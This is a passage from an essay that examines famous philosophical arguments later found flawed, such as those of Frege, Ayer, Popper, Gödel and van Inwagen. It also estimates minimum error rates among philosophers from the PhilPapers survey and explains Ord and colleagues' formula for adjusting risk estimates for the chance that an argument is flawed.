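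2. Numbers are extensions of a certain kind.
3. The laws of arithmetic follow from this definition and the laws of logic.
4. Therefore arithmetic is part of logic.

Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege in June 1902, while the second volume of Frege's *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* was being printed, to say that Basic Law V leads to a contradiction. The law implies that every concept has an extension, which is the collection of things the concept applies to. Some collections are not members of themselves. For example, the collection of planets is not a planet. By Basic Law V, there is a collection R of all the collections that are not members of themselves. If R is a member of itself, it fails the condition for membership, so it is not a member. If R is not a member of itself, it meets the condition, so it is a member. Because any statement can be derived from a contradiction, Frege's system could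 prove false statements such as 1 + 1 = 3.

Frege accepted this within days. The error had lasted nine years. It was in Basic Law V, the one law he had worried about. He had written in 1893 that if anyone disputed his system, it would be over that law. He added an appendix to the second volume with a weaker law, but that also gives a contradiction as soon as there are two different objects.

Most of Frege's mathematics survived. He had needed Basic Law V mainly to derive the counting principle that there are as many Fs as Gs exactly when one can pair them off with none left over. Crispin Wright argued in 1983 that the laws of arithmetic follow from this principle alone, and others showed that it is consistent if a standard theory of numbers is. Philosophers now disagree about whether the principle belongs to logic, because it implies that there are infinitely many objects and critics doubt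 that logic could guarantee that.

### Ayer's test for meaningful statements

In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer tried to dispose of metaphysics by showing that its claims have no meaning:

1. A statement that is not settled by definitions is meaningful only if it is verifiable.
2. A statement is verifiable if, together with some other premises, it implies an observation that those premises do not imply on their own.
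3. Metaphysical statements are not verifiable.
4. Therefore metaphysical statements are meaningless.

Ayer's definition of "verifiable" was far too broad, as Isaiah Berlin soon pointed out. Ayer's own example of nonsense was "The Absolute is lazy." Combined with the premise "If the Absolute is lazy, this is white," it implies the observation "This is white," which the premise alone does not imply. That is enough for the nonsense to count as verifiable under Ayer's definition, and the same method works for any statement.

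Ayer's second edition, in 1946, restricted which other premises could be used. In this version, a statement is directly verifiable if it reports an observation, or if it implies a new observation when combined only with reports of observations. It is indirectly verifiable if it implies a new directly verifiable statement when combined with premises that are themselves verifiable or true by definition.

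Alonzo Church refuted the new definition in a short review in 1949. He needed only three observations, none of which implies another, such as that a bell is ringing, a lamp is on and a door is open. From these he could build a sentence like this one:

*Either the bell is not ringing and the lamp is on, or the door is open and the Absolute is not lazy.*

Ayer wanted his test of verifiability to exclude both "The Absolute is lazy" and its negation, but one of them must pass. The proof uses the sentence "Either the bell is not ringing and the lamp is on, or the door is open and the Absolute is not lazy". Combined with "The bell is ringing", this sentence implies that the door is open, so it is directly verifiable. Combined with "The Absolute is lazy", it implies that the lamp is on, so "The Absolute is lazy" is indirectly verifiable, unless the long sentence already implies by itself that the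 lamp is on. In that case, "The Absolute is not lazy" and "The door is open" together imply that the lamp is on, which makes "The Absolute is not lazy" directly verifiable. The same argument shows that, for any statement, either it or its negation passes the test.

Ayer's revised definition of verifiability lasted three years, until Alonzo Church refuted it in 1949. Church had not shown that every such definition must fail, and philosophers kept proposing new ones. Crispin Wright offered one in 1989, in a paper subtitled *Another Puncture, Another Patch*. In the 1970s, Ayer told the broadcaster Bryan Magee that nearly all of his book *Language, Truth and Logic* was false, though he still approved of its general approach.

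### Popper's definition of closeness to the truth

Karl Popper thought that scientific theories are probably all false but that science still makes progress. To make sense of this, he needed to say how one false theory can be nearer the truth than another. His argument, published in 1963, was roughly:

1. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A has all of B's true consequences and B has all of A's false ones, and the two theories do not match exactly in both respects.
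2. By this definition, one false theory can be closer to the truth than another.
3. Therefore science can get closer to the truth by replacing one false theory with another.

In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that the second step is wrong. Suppose that A is false, so that it has some false consequence f, and that A is closer to the truth than B. There are two ways this could happen, and neither works:

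- A has a true consequence t that B lacks. Then "f and t" is a false consequence of A. B does not imply it, because B would then imply t. So A has a false consequence that B lacks, which the definition forbids.
- B has a false consequence g that A lacks. The statement "if f, then g" counts as true in logic because f is false, and B implies it because B implies g. A does not imply it, because A implies f and would then also imply g. So B has a true consequence that A lacks, which the definition also forbids.

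Popper's definition therefore never counts a false theory as closer to the truth than another theory. The solar system has eight planets, but under it "There are nine" is no closer to the truth than "There are fifty".

Nobody published this proof for 11 years, although it needs only elementary logic. Popper accepted it and said that the idea of closeness to the truth was still useful without a formal definition. Others proposed new definitions, many of which count how many basic facts a theory gets right. Miller also objected to that approach, because the count depends on which facts are treated as basic. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. One forecast says cold, rainy and windy, which is one mistake, and another says cold, dry and still, which is three. Call the weather "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold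 and still. In these words the true description is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. The first forecast becomes cold, not Minnesotan and not Arizonan, which is three mistakes, and the second becomes cold, Minnesotan and Arizonan, which is one.

Both vocabularies can express the same facts, so a count of mistakes depends on which one is used. Defenders of the new definitions reply that "rainy" is a more natural category than "Minnesotan". That may be right, but there is no proof of it.

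### Gödel's axioms for the existence of God

In 1970 the logician Kurt Gödel wrote down a short argument that God exists. It uses an undefined notion of a "positive" property, which readers can take to mean roughly a good one. In the version by Dana Scott, another logician, it runs:

1. For every property, either it or its opposite is positive, but not both.
2. If a positive property necessarily implies another property, the other one is positive too.
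3. So for each positive property, it is possible that something has it. (An impossible property implies every property, including its own opposite, so if it were positive, its opposite would be too.)
4. A being is God-like if it has every positive property. Being God-like is itself positive, so a God-like being is possible.
5. An essence of a being is a property that the being has and that necessarily implies all its other properties. Being God-like is an essence of any God-like being.
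6. A being exists necessarily if each of its essences must belong to something. Necessary existence is positive, so a God-like being has it.
7. So it is possible that a God-like being exists necessarily. In the modal logic that the argument uses, whatever is possibly necessary is true, so a God-like being exists, and exists necessarily.

Step 5 of Gödel's manuscript leaves out the words "that the being has", so a being's essence need not be a property it has. Nothing can have the property of not being identical with itself. That property therefore necessarily implies every property, and under Gödel's definition it is an essence of everything. For any being to exist necessarily, there would then have to be something that is not identical with itself. So nothing could exist necessarily, although steps 3 and 6 imply that something could.

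The famous logician Kurt Gödel wrote an ontological argument for God's existence whose axioms turned out to be inconsistent. *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* (Benzmüller and Paleo, 2016) reported the flaw 46 years after his manuscript. According to *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019), the theorem prover Leo-II detected it during experiments on the argument, and a small change Scott made while transcribing Gödel's notes had removed it from his own version. In *Odifreddi* (2022), a mailing-list exchange, Benzmüller said he knew of no earlier report of the problem, and the mathematician Timothy Chow called it a minor, fixable bug. Chow has a point, since adding a single clause fixes the inconsistency, but without that clause the axioms also prove that God does not exist.

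Scott's version has a different problem, called modal collapse, which Jordan Howard Sobel pointed out in 1987. His axioms imply that every truth is necessary, so nothing could have been otherwise. Suppose it is raining in Oslo. The logic counts existing while it rains in Oslo as a property, so any God-like being has that property. Being God-like necessarily implies all of that being's properties, and such a being necessarily exists, so it is necessarily raining in Oslo. The same reasoning applies to every other truth. *Computer-supported Analysis of Positive Properties, Ultrafilters and Modal Collapse* (Benzmüller and Fuenmayor, 2019) confirmed by computer that variants by C. Anthony Anderson and Melvin Fitting avoid modal collapse.

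Benzmüller and Scott have since found two ways to remove the inconsistency while staying close to Gödel's manuscript. *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (Benzmüller, 2026) translates their whole study into Lean and records the axioms each theorem uses. In Scott's version, the same fairly weak modal logic is enough to derive both God's necessary existence and modal collapse.

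These programs can determine whether the axioms are consistent and what follows from them, but not whether necessary existence is a positive property or whether it makes sense to divide all properties into positive ones and their opposites. Critics of the argument mostly object to the axioms, so most of their objections still apply to a consistent version.

### Van Inwagen's rule Beta

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world in the distant past, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. Peter van Inwagen argued in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983) that it rules out free will. He reasoned about truths that nobody has, or ever had, any choice about, and used two rules:

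- **Alpha:** if something is necessarily true, nobody has a choice about it.
- **Beta:** if nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about "if p, then q", then nobody has a choice about q.

Suppose that Ann raises her hand. The argument is then:

1. If determinism is true, it is necessary that if the past was as it was, then if the laws are as they are, Ann raises her hand.
2. By Alpha, nobody has a choice about that whole conditional.
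3. Nobody has a choice about the past.
4. By Beta, nobody has a choice about "if the laws are as they are, Ann raises her hand".
5. Nobody has a choice about the laws.
6. By Beta again, nobody has a choice about whether Ann raises her hand.

Thomas McKay and David Johnson published a counterexample in 1996. They first noticed that Alpha and Beta together imply that if nobody has a choice about p and nobody has a choice about q, then nobody has a choice about "p and q". This follows because it is necessarily true that if p, then if q, then both p and q. By Alpha, nobody has a choice about that conditional, and applying Beta twice gives the result.

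Suppose Ann could have tossed a coin but did not. The coin did not land heads, and Ann had no choice about that, because she could not have made it land heads. For the same reason, she had no choice about its not landing tails. But she did have a choice about its landing neither heads nor tails, because she could have tossed it. The further rule therefore fails. Since hardly anyone would give up Alpha, the fault must be in Beta.

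Van Inwagen conceded the point in 2000 and repaired his argument by strengthening the meaning of having no choice. Following a suggestion by McKay and Johnson, he said that nobody has a choice about p if nobody could have done anything that *might* have made p false. Ann could have tossed the coin and it might have landed heads, so in this sense she did have a choice about its not landing heads, and the counterexample fails. Alicia Finch and Ted Warfield had proposed another repair in 1998. They start from the single premise that nobody has a choice about the past and the laws of nature taken together, and add the rule that nobody has a choice about anything that necessarily follows from a truth nobody has a choice about. The coin example doesn't refute this rule, because the rule never combines two separate truths.

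The invalid step went uncorrected for 13 years, and the repaired versions of the argument are now generally thought to be valid. Philosophers who think free will is compatible with determinism reject a premise instead, as David Lewis did in 1981. In his view, Ann is able to keep her hand down, and if she had, the laws would have been slightly different, but this doesn't mean she can break a law of nature. It is much harder to test whether that distinction is convincing than whether Beta is valid.

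### Von Neumann on hidden variables

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probability of a measurement's result. Some physicists thought that each particle also has further properties, called hidden variables, that fix the result in advance. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that many readers took to exclude them:

1. Quantum theory represents each measurable quantity by a mathematical object called an operator, and the sum of two such operators represents a further quantity.
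2. In any collection of particles, the average of that further quantity is the sum of the other two averages.
3. It follows that the averages in every collection obey the usual quantum formula.
4. By that formula, no collection gives the same result every time for every quantity.
5. Hidden variables would allow such collections, because one could group together particles whose hidden variables are all the same.
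6. Therefore there are no hidden variables.

The flaw is in step 2. The averages do add up for every collection that physicists can prepare, but von Neumann also assumed this for the imaginary collections in step 5. For example, in suitable units, measuring a particle's spin along either of two perpendicular directions gives +1 or −1, while measuring the quantity that corresponds to their sum gives √2 or −√2. In a collection where every particle gives the same results, the averages are those results. If the averages added up, √2 or −√2 would have to be the sum of two numbers that are each +1 or −1, which is impossible because such sums are −2, 0 or 2. But physicists measure the third quantity with a magnet turned in another direction, so its result for a single particle need not be the sum of the results that the other two experiments would have given.

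The philosopher Grete Hermann made this objection in 1935, three years after von Neumann's book, but few physicists noticed. In 1952 David Bohm published a theory with hidden variables that makes the same predictions as quantum mechanics, which would have been impossible if the proof had shown what people thought. The objection became widely known only in 1966, when John Bell, who later called the proof "not merely false but foolish", explained which assumption was at fault.

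Jeffrey Bub in 2010 and Dennis Dieks in 2017 defended von Neumann, arguing that he meant to show only that nobody can add hidden variables while keeping quantum theory's way of representing quantities, which is correct. David Mermin and Rüdiger Schack replied in 2018 that von Neumann did overlook the weakness of his assumption. They disagree partly about what he intended, but nobody disputes the mathematics. As with the proof for the Wi-Fi protocol WPA2, a correct theorem covered less than its users supposed.

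Bell and others later proved stronger theorems from weaker assumptions. These exclude large classes of hidden-variable theories but not Bohm's, in which a measurement in one place can immediately affect a particle far away. Physicists disagree about whether such an effect is acceptable, so the question von Neumann seemed to have settled is still open.

### Jackson and the knowledge argument

In 1982, Frank Jackson argued against physicalism, the view that all facts are physical facts. He imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room.

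1. In the room, Mary learns every physical fact about colour and colour vision.
2. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red.
3. So there is a fact that she did not know in the room.
4. That fact is not physical, so physicalism is false.

Jackson concluded that experiences have features that no physical description includes and that have no effect on the physical world. By 1998 he had changed his mind. One difficulty was that features with no effects could not cause Mary to exclaim when she sees red, or have caused Jackson to write about her, so it is hard to see how anyone's words could be evidence for them. Jackson later argued that Mary comes to represent the world in a new way without learning a new fact, so the argument fails at the third step.

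Jackson took 16 years to change his mind, and no counterexample was involved. Other philosophers had already given similar replies. Lewis and Laurence Nemirow, for instance, said that Mary gains an ability to recognise and imagine red, but no information. Jackson's change of mind is some evidence against the argument, because few people had thought about it more or had more reason to want it to succeed. But he was also persuaded by the general success of physical explanations in science, which is a reason to think that some step is wrong but doesn't show which one. David Chalmers and others still defend the argument.

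### Aumann's theorem on agreeing to disagree

Robert Aumann, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, proved in 1976 that two people cannot "agree to disagree" under certain conditions. They must have a common prior, meaning that they assigned the same probabilities to everything before they learned anything. Their present probabilities for some event must also be common knowledge, so that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Then the two probabilities are equal. The proof is short:

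1. Ann and Bob each learn something that narrows down the possibilities. Ann's possible findings divide all the possibilities into groups, and Bob's divide them into different groups.
2. Let C be the smallest set of possibilities that is common knowledge between them. C consists of whole groups of Ann's, and also of whole groups of Bob's.
3. Ann's probability is common knowledge, so it must be the same in each of her groups within C, and therefore in C as a whole.
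4. In the same way, Bob's probability is the event's probability in C as a whole.
5. They had the same prior, so these are the same number.

If C contains 100 equally likely possibilities and Ann's probability is 60%, the event happens in 60 of them. If Bob's probability were 50%, the event would also have to happen in exactly 50 of them, and these cannot both be true.

On 1 June 2026, Fortune published *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (Lichtenberg 2026), which reported that Axiom Math's system had found a gap in this proof. A revised version replaced "a broken proof" in the headline with "an unproven proof" and added a comment from Scott Kominers, a Harvard economist who worked on the project, that the proof "was implicitly relying on more than people realized". Neither version identifies a step that fails. Both say incorrectly that nobody had proved the theorem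 before Axiom did. The textbook *Game Theory* (2015), for example, contains a proof.

Aumann's agreement theorem stands. Axiom's Lean repository, *Agree to Disagree*, contains a full formalisation, and the title of the accompanying paper calls the work "assumption accounting", which is more accurate than saying it found a broken proof. In *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, the computer scientist Aaronson asked what the formalisation had taught anyone, since people had known for half a century that the theorem needs a common prior. A reader answered that it needs less. Ann and Bob only have to agree on the probability of the one event given C, because the proof above uses nothing else about their priors.

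Aumann's verbal summary of the theorem has a more serious weakness, which a philosopher found without a computer. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman (2014) pointed out that the proof requires common knowledge of several things the summary does not mention. The people must commonly know what their shared prior is, that each of them updates it by the standard rule, that each learns only truths, and that whoever knows something knows that they know it. Lederman gave examples where one of these conditions is missing and people with a common prior do agree to disagree.

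Two people with the same prior can have different probabilities for an event, even when those probabilities are common knowledge, if one of them doesn't know that they share a prior. In a small example, there are four possibilities, w₁ to w₄, and Ann and Bob both start with probabilities of 2/6, 1/6, 2/6 and 1/6. The event happens in w₁ and w₄, and the truth is w₁. Ann learns that the truth is w₁ or w₂, so her probability for the event is 2/3. Bob learns that it is w₁ or w₃, so his is 1/2. If the truth had been w₃ or w₄, Ann would have learned that, but she would also have started from a different prior, with w₄ twice as likely as w₃, so her probability would still have been 2/3. If the truth had been w₂ or w₄, Bob would have learned that, and his probability would still have been 1/2. Both probabilities are therefore common knowledge, although they differ. Bob doesn't know that he and Ann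 share a prior, because he cannot rule out w₃, where hers would have been different.

Philosophers and economists have used the summary as a premise. Reasonable people who know each other's views often continue to disagree, so some authors concluded that reasonable people do not share a common prior. Lederman's examples show that this does not follow without the extra assumptions. According to the Oxford thesis *Uncommon Knowledge*, a related agreement theorem that John Geanakoplos claimed in 1989 did need correcting, and the thesis repairs it.

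### Why the disputes continue

| Argument | Stated | Flaw shown, or author's change of mind | Years | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frege, arithmetic as logic | 1893 | 1902 | 9 | Arithmetic derived from a principle about counting |
| Von Neumann, hidden variables | 1932 | 1935, widely known from 1966 | 3 or 34 | Theorems with weaker assumptions |
| Ayer, revised test of meaning | 1946 | 1949 | 3 | Further definitions, none generally accepted |
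| Popper, closeness to the truth | 1963 | 1974 | 11 | Definitions based on similarity |
| Gödel, existence of God | 1970 | 2016 | 46 | Consistent versions |
| Jackson, knowledge argument | 1982 | 1998 | 16 | Others defend the original |
| Van Inwagen, free will | 1983 | 1996 | 13 | New definition of having no choice |

Both the delays and the mistakes are similar to those in well-known cases of error in mathematics. Van Inwagen's rule Beta looked as natural as Kempe's two colour swaps. People relied on von Neumann's result without rereading the proof, as they did with Roos's theorem.

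But a repaired philosophical argument, unlike a repaired proof, may not settle the question. Mathematicians had no reason to keep arguing about whether four colours are enough after Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem, but when van Inwagen replaced Beta, his opponents turned to the premise about the laws of nature. Someone who is surer that people have free will than that nobody has any choice about the laws can reasonably reject that premise, even though the argument is now valid.

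Most of the refutations also left open whether the conclusion was true. Russell did not show that arithmetic falls outside logic, and Church did not show that metaphysics is meaningful. The refuted arguments are like flawed proofs of theorems that may still be true. Von Neumann's argument is the main exception, because Bohm's theory is a counterexample to its conclusion that hidden variables are impossible.

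All seven cases come from a small and unusual part of philosophy. Church could refute Ayer's definition in a few lines because Ayer had stated it exactly, and a computer could find the flaw in Gödel's axioms because Gödel had written them in symbols. Most philosophers argue in ordinary prose, so a defender can often answer a counterexample by saying that the critic has misunderstood a word. Such arguments may contain just as many invalid steps, but it is much harder to get anyone to agree that they do.

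## Can an error rate be given for philosophy?

Nobody has measured what share of philosophical arguments fail. But when philosophers give incompatible answers to the same question, some of them must be wrong, and a survey of their answers can be used to work out the minimum share. In a 2020 survey, at least 38% of the philosophers who took a side on whether the mind is physical were wrong.

### Why errata and retractions are no guide

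A philosophy journal may print an erratum for a misquoted passage or retract a paper for plagiarism, but it does not normally do either when someone refutes a paper's argument. The refutation appears as a new article, and the old one stays in print. Frank Jackson later gave up the knowledge argument, and Peter van Inwagen gave up rule Beta, but students still read the original texts. Counting retractions would therefore give a failure rate near zero even if most arguments failed.

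Using a result also exposes fewer mistakes in philosophy than in mathematics, where an error often surfaces when somebody tries to apply the theorem. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) points out that philosophers have divided their big questions into small technical ones, as if they relied on one another's findings, yet many of them doubt that anyone should settle a philosophical question on an expert's word. If philosophers don't build on an argument, its mistakes spread less but may also go unnoticed.

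The seven famous failed arguments, from Frege's to van Inwagen's, do not give a rate either, because nobody knows how many comparable arguments there are. To get one, researchers would have to sample published arguments and agree on whether each one fails. No such count seems to exist, although there is a count of philosophers' opinions.

### The least that philosophers can be wrong

David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the PhilPapers Survey in October and November 2020. They invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. For each question, respondents could accept an answer, lean towards it, or choose another response, such as saying that the question is too unclear to answer.

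If the answers to a question exclude one another, at most one is true, and everyone who holds a different one is wrong. The fewest people are wrong if the most popular answer is true. On the mind, 900 respondents favoured physicalism and 556 rejected it, so 38% of those who took a side are wrong if physicalism is true, and 62% are wrong if it is false.

| Question | Published answers | Smallest possible share wrong, among those who took a side | Share wrong if the least popular answer is true |
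|---|---|---|---|
| God | Atheism 66.9%, theism 18.9%, other 14.0% | 22% | 78% |
| Free will | Compatibilism 59.2%, libertarianism 18.8%, no free will 11.2%, other 11.4% | 34% | 87% |
| Mind | Physicalism 51.9%, non-physicalism 32.1%, other 15.9% | 38% | 62% |

Compatibilists think that people could have free will even if determinism were true. Libertarians think that people have free will and that determinism would rule it out.

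These minimums hold only if each question has a true answer and both sides mean the same thing by it. If two philosophers disagree about whether the mind is physical only because they use "physical" differently, both could be right. Leaning towards a false answer is also a milder mistake than accepting it. The response rate was low, but using the percentages Bourget and Chalmers corrected for respondents' gender and specialism changes each minimum by less than one percentage point. Respondents may still differ from other philosophers in ways that nobody has corrected for.

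If philosophers' answers to these three questions were unrelated, at most about 32% of those who took a side on all three would be right about all of them. But the answers are related, since theists are much less likely than atheists to be physicalists. The true maximum is therefore probably higher than 32%, but it can't be much above 62%, the largest share that can be right about the mind.

Restricting the count to specialists doesn't remove the problem. Among specialists in the philosophy of religion who took a side, 78% were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers, so most of one group must be wrong. The specialists know the arguments better, but people who already believe in God may be more likely to choose the field.

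The first survey, in 2009, covered 99 leading departments, so PhilPeople, the website that publishes the results, compares those departments with 100 similar ones from 2020. In these departments, atheism rose from 72.8% to 74.2%, compatibilism from 59.1% to 62.8%, and physicalism from 56.5% to 57.4%. The smallest possible share of wrong answers fell from 17% to 14% on God, from 30% to 27% on free will, and from 32% to 31% on the mind. This does not necessarily mean that philosophers made fewer errors, because if physicalism is false, a slightly larger share of them were wrong in 2020 than in 2009.

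Among philosophers who answered both surveys, support for most answers shifted by less than two percentage points. This suggests that few of them changed their minds, although changes in opposite directions would cancel out in the totals.

If everyone agreed, the minimum error rate would be zero, but everyone could still be wrong. For most of 81 years, mathematicians wrongly agreed that Josip Plemelj had solved Hilbert's 21st problem.

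### Wrong conclusions and bad arguments

The minimums concern conclusions and cannot give a failure rate for arguments. Suppose philosophers have published ten deductive arguments that the mind is physical and ten that it is not. The ten with the false conclusion must all be unsound, though all twenty could be valid.

The ten arguments on the correct side could also be unsound. "Every number that ends in 7 is prime, and 17 ends in 7, so 17 is prime" is valid and has a true conclusion, but its first premise is false, because 27 is not prime. So between ten and twenty of the arguments are unsound, and anywhere from none to all twenty are invalid. The survey does not provide even these ranges, because it counts philosophers rather than arguments.

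It also cannot identify sound arguments by showing which ones persuade people, because a reader who mistakenly rejects a premise of a sound argument will not be convinced by it.

### Van Inwagen's test

In his 2006 book on the problem of evil, van Inwagen proposed a test for whether an argument succeeds. As Hu explains in *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?*, an argument passes if an ideal debater could use it to convert an audience of ideal agnostics despite the efforts of an ideal opponent. The debaters and the audience are as intelligent and honest as possible and have unlimited time and patience, and the audience starts with no leaning either way. Van Inwagen thinks hardly any argument for a substantive philosophical thesis would pass, and the failures would include his own argument that determinism rules out free will.

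Van Inwagen (2005), in *The Problem of Evil*, shows how such a debate would go. An atheist argues that an all-powerful, morally perfect God would not allow evil, that evil exists, and that there is therefore no God. The opponent replies with a story in which God has a good reason to allow evil. The agnostics only need to think the story might well be true given that God exists. They then have a reason to doubt the first premise, so they stay agnostic and the argument fails. Few arguments would pass this test, because an opponent needs only to raise a serious doubt about one premise.

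Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Being Freedom and Method* observes that, if van Inwagen is right, there is reason in advance to expect any new argument for a substantive conclusion to fail. A high failure rate would not necessarily mean a high error rate, because a sound argument fails van Inwagen's test if its audience cannot tell that its premises are true. Hu points out that the audience shares the common beliefs of its time, so an argument can also pass the test and have a false conclusion.

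Nobody can run the test, either. The reviewer doubts that anyone but God could know what an ideal audience would conclude. Van Inwagen's estimate is therefore a judgement about an imaginary debate, and the main evidence for it is disagreement among real philosophers, who are far from an ideal audience.

Fischer and Tognazzini (2007) argue in *Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure* that the test is too strict. A draft of their article, *Evil and Philosophical Failure*, recounts that van Inwagen had considered requiring an argument to convert a determined opponent, but rejected this because he doubted that any argument for a substantive conclusion could do it. By his own account, almost no such argument can convert neutral listeners either, so the same objection seems to apply to the test he chose.

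Sarah McGrath and Thomas Kelly argue that the test gives the wrong verdict on the best possible arguments. A short, obviously valid argument from premises that everyone knows should count as a success if any argument does. But perfect reasoners who know the premises would already have drawn the conclusion, so there would be no agnostics among them for the argument to convert.

Hu replies that someone can know two facts without ever putting them together. For example, a person may know that flowers are plants' reproductive organs and that people send flowers to graves, but never have thought that people send reproductive organs to graves. McGrath and Kelly could answer that an audience with unlimited patience would work through all the combinations. Hu suggests stipulating that the audience gains its unlimited patience only when the debate begins. This may rescue the definition, but the result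 then depends on exactly how one describes the imaginary audience, which is another reason not to treat the result as a measurement.

### Why philosophers do not converge

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers (2014) makes the more modest claim that philosophers have converged less on the truth about their big questions than mathematicians and natural scientists have on theirs. In the 2009 survey, only one of the 30 questions had an answer with more than 80% support: that the external world exists and we can know about it. On 23 of the questions, the leading answer had less than 60%.

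Chalmers counts about ten of the 23 problems that Hilbert set in 1900 as clearly solved and seven as partly solved, while none of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy* has led to universal agreement. The comparison is suggestive but not quite fair, since Hilbert set problems for mathematicians to solve and Russell introduced beginners to old controversies.

Chalmers's explanation is that philosophers can usually reject a premise without giving up much, whereas a mathematician who denies an axiom or a physicist who denies a well-replicated observation gives up a great deal. A philosopher who dislikes a conclusion can work backwards to the premise they need to reject, and then defend a more complicated version of the original view. Arguments therefore tend to eliminate crude versions of a theory but not the theory itself. This explains why disagreement lasts,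 but it does not show that the arguments are bad, because some people who reject a premise may be rejecting a true one.

### Solved problems and established facts

In *Philosophical Progress* (2017), Daniel Stoljar argues that philosophers have solved many of their past problems, and that people overlook this because philosophers give new questions the names of old ones. René Descartes, for example, thought that matter could only take up space and push other matter around, and asked how a mind could be related to anything like that. Physicists have abandoned this account of matter, so his version of the mind–body problem no longer arises, but philosophers use the same name for newer questions about consciousness.

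If Stoljar is right, surveys make philosophy look less successful than it is, because they mainly cover questions still in dispute. But solving problems does not imply a low error rate. Every philosopher who gave a rejected answer to a now-solved problem was wrong, and nobody has counted how many did.

A different reply starts from facts outside philosophy. Daly, in *Persistent Philosophical Disagreement*, quotes van Inwagen's claim that in metaphysics "there are no established facts to be learned". Ballantyne (2013), in *Knockdown Arguments*, answers that established facts in other fields imply philosophical theses. Astronomers have established that the Earth rotates, so there is motion, which the ancient philosopher Zeno argued was impossible. The pianist Oscar Peterson was born in 1925, so the world did not begin five minutes ago. It is hard to accept either of these facts and deny the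 conclusion drawn from it.

Ballantyne calls an argument "knockdown" if anyone who understands it would be seriously irrational to reject it, unless they had reason to doubt their understanding. On this definition, disagreement is weak evidence that philosophy has no knockdown arguments, since people may misunderstand an argument or be biased against it. Ballantyne's examples refute the claim that no philosophical argument is conclusive, but hardly anyone doubted their conclusions, and they do not settle questions about God, free will or the mind. Even a knockdown argument can have a false conclusion. Ballantyne thinks that nineteenth-century physicists had one for the existence of the ether, a nonexistent substance that was supposed to carry light.

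### Negative and conditional results

Chalmers and van Inwagen both allow that philosophers agree more often on negative theses (that some theory is false). Chalmers adds that they also agree more often on conditional theses (that one claim follows if another is true). The repaired versions of van Inwagen's argument about free will give a conditional result, because people on both sides can accept that the conclusion follows from the premises.

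The standard example of a negative result is Edmund Gettier's 1963 refutation of the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose you look at a clock that shows three o'clock, and it is three o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Your belief is true and you have a good reason for it, but most people would say you don't know the time. Chalmers and van Inwagen both treat the refutation as one of the few things philosophers have settled.

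The 2020 survey suggests it is less settled than they thought. Of about 1,000 respondents who answered a question about the analysis of knowledge, 23.6% accepted or leaned towards justified true belief. Some may have meant only that it is roughly right, and many were not specialists in the theory of knowledge. Even so, if Gettier was right, almost a quarter of those respondents favoured a false theory more than fifty years after he refuted it.

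For a contested question like this one, the survey supports a statement such as "at least 38% of the respondents who took a side on the mind are wrong". That figure does not apply to philosophical claims in general, because Bourget and Chalmers did not choose their questions at random. There is no corresponding figure, not even a minimum, for the arguments behind respondents' answers.

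## How much should confidence fall because an argument might be wrong?

Suppose a report concludes that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Readers should usually put the chance higher, because the report's reasoning may contain a mistake, and mistakes are far more common than one in a billion. How much higher depends on how often arguments of that kind fail and how likely the catastrophe would be if this one failed. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a formula that combines the two.

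### The formula

Let X stand for the catastrophe happening and A for the argument being sound. The argument is either sound or not, so the probability of X is the probability of "X and A" plus the probability of "X and not A". The probability of "X and A" is P(X | A), the probability of X given that A is true, multiplied by P(A). Splitting up "X and not A" in the same way gives:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

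The report estimates only P(X | A), here one in a billion. Ord and colleagues suppose that a solid-looking argument still has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe would be unlikely even then, again one in a thousand. So:

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The risk, P(X), is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so the risk would still be about one in a million even if the report had concluded that the catastrophe was impossible.

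The report's figure can hold only if other evidence also makes the catastrophe unlikely. If the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, P(X | not A) must be one in a million or less to keep the total below two in a billion. Sometimes such evidence exists. If someone found a mistake in a proof that dropping a pencil cannot destroy the world, people would still think it safe to drop one, because there is no known way for a pencil to cause such destruction.

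A flaw might also mean that the true risk is lower than the report's figure. Ord and colleagues reply that a probability of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. For a moderate risk, the correction might only change 10% to 10.001%. They also apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong, in which case readers should take the report's figure at face value, the estimate is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million. That is still about a hundred times the report's figure.

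The formula also applies to proofs. If X means that a theorem is false, P(X | A) is zero for a sound proof, so the chance that the theorem is false is P(not A) × P(X | not A). For the papers that George Bergman reviewed, those two factors were one third and 11 in 28, which gives about 13%.

### Where the one in a thousand comes from

Ord and colleagues support their figure with retractions in biomedicine. In 2007 Murat Cokol and colleagues found that journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research. Using a statistical model, they estimated the rate would be 0.1% to 1% if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

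This estimate is a rough guide at best. Some retractions are for misconduct, and another study that Ord and colleagues cite attributed 62% to honest error. If that share applied here, the range would fall to between about 0.06% and 0.6%. In addition, most biomedical papers report experiments or observations, while the argument that a particle collider is safe is mainly theory and calculation. Ord and colleagues accept that the hard sciences may have fewer errors.

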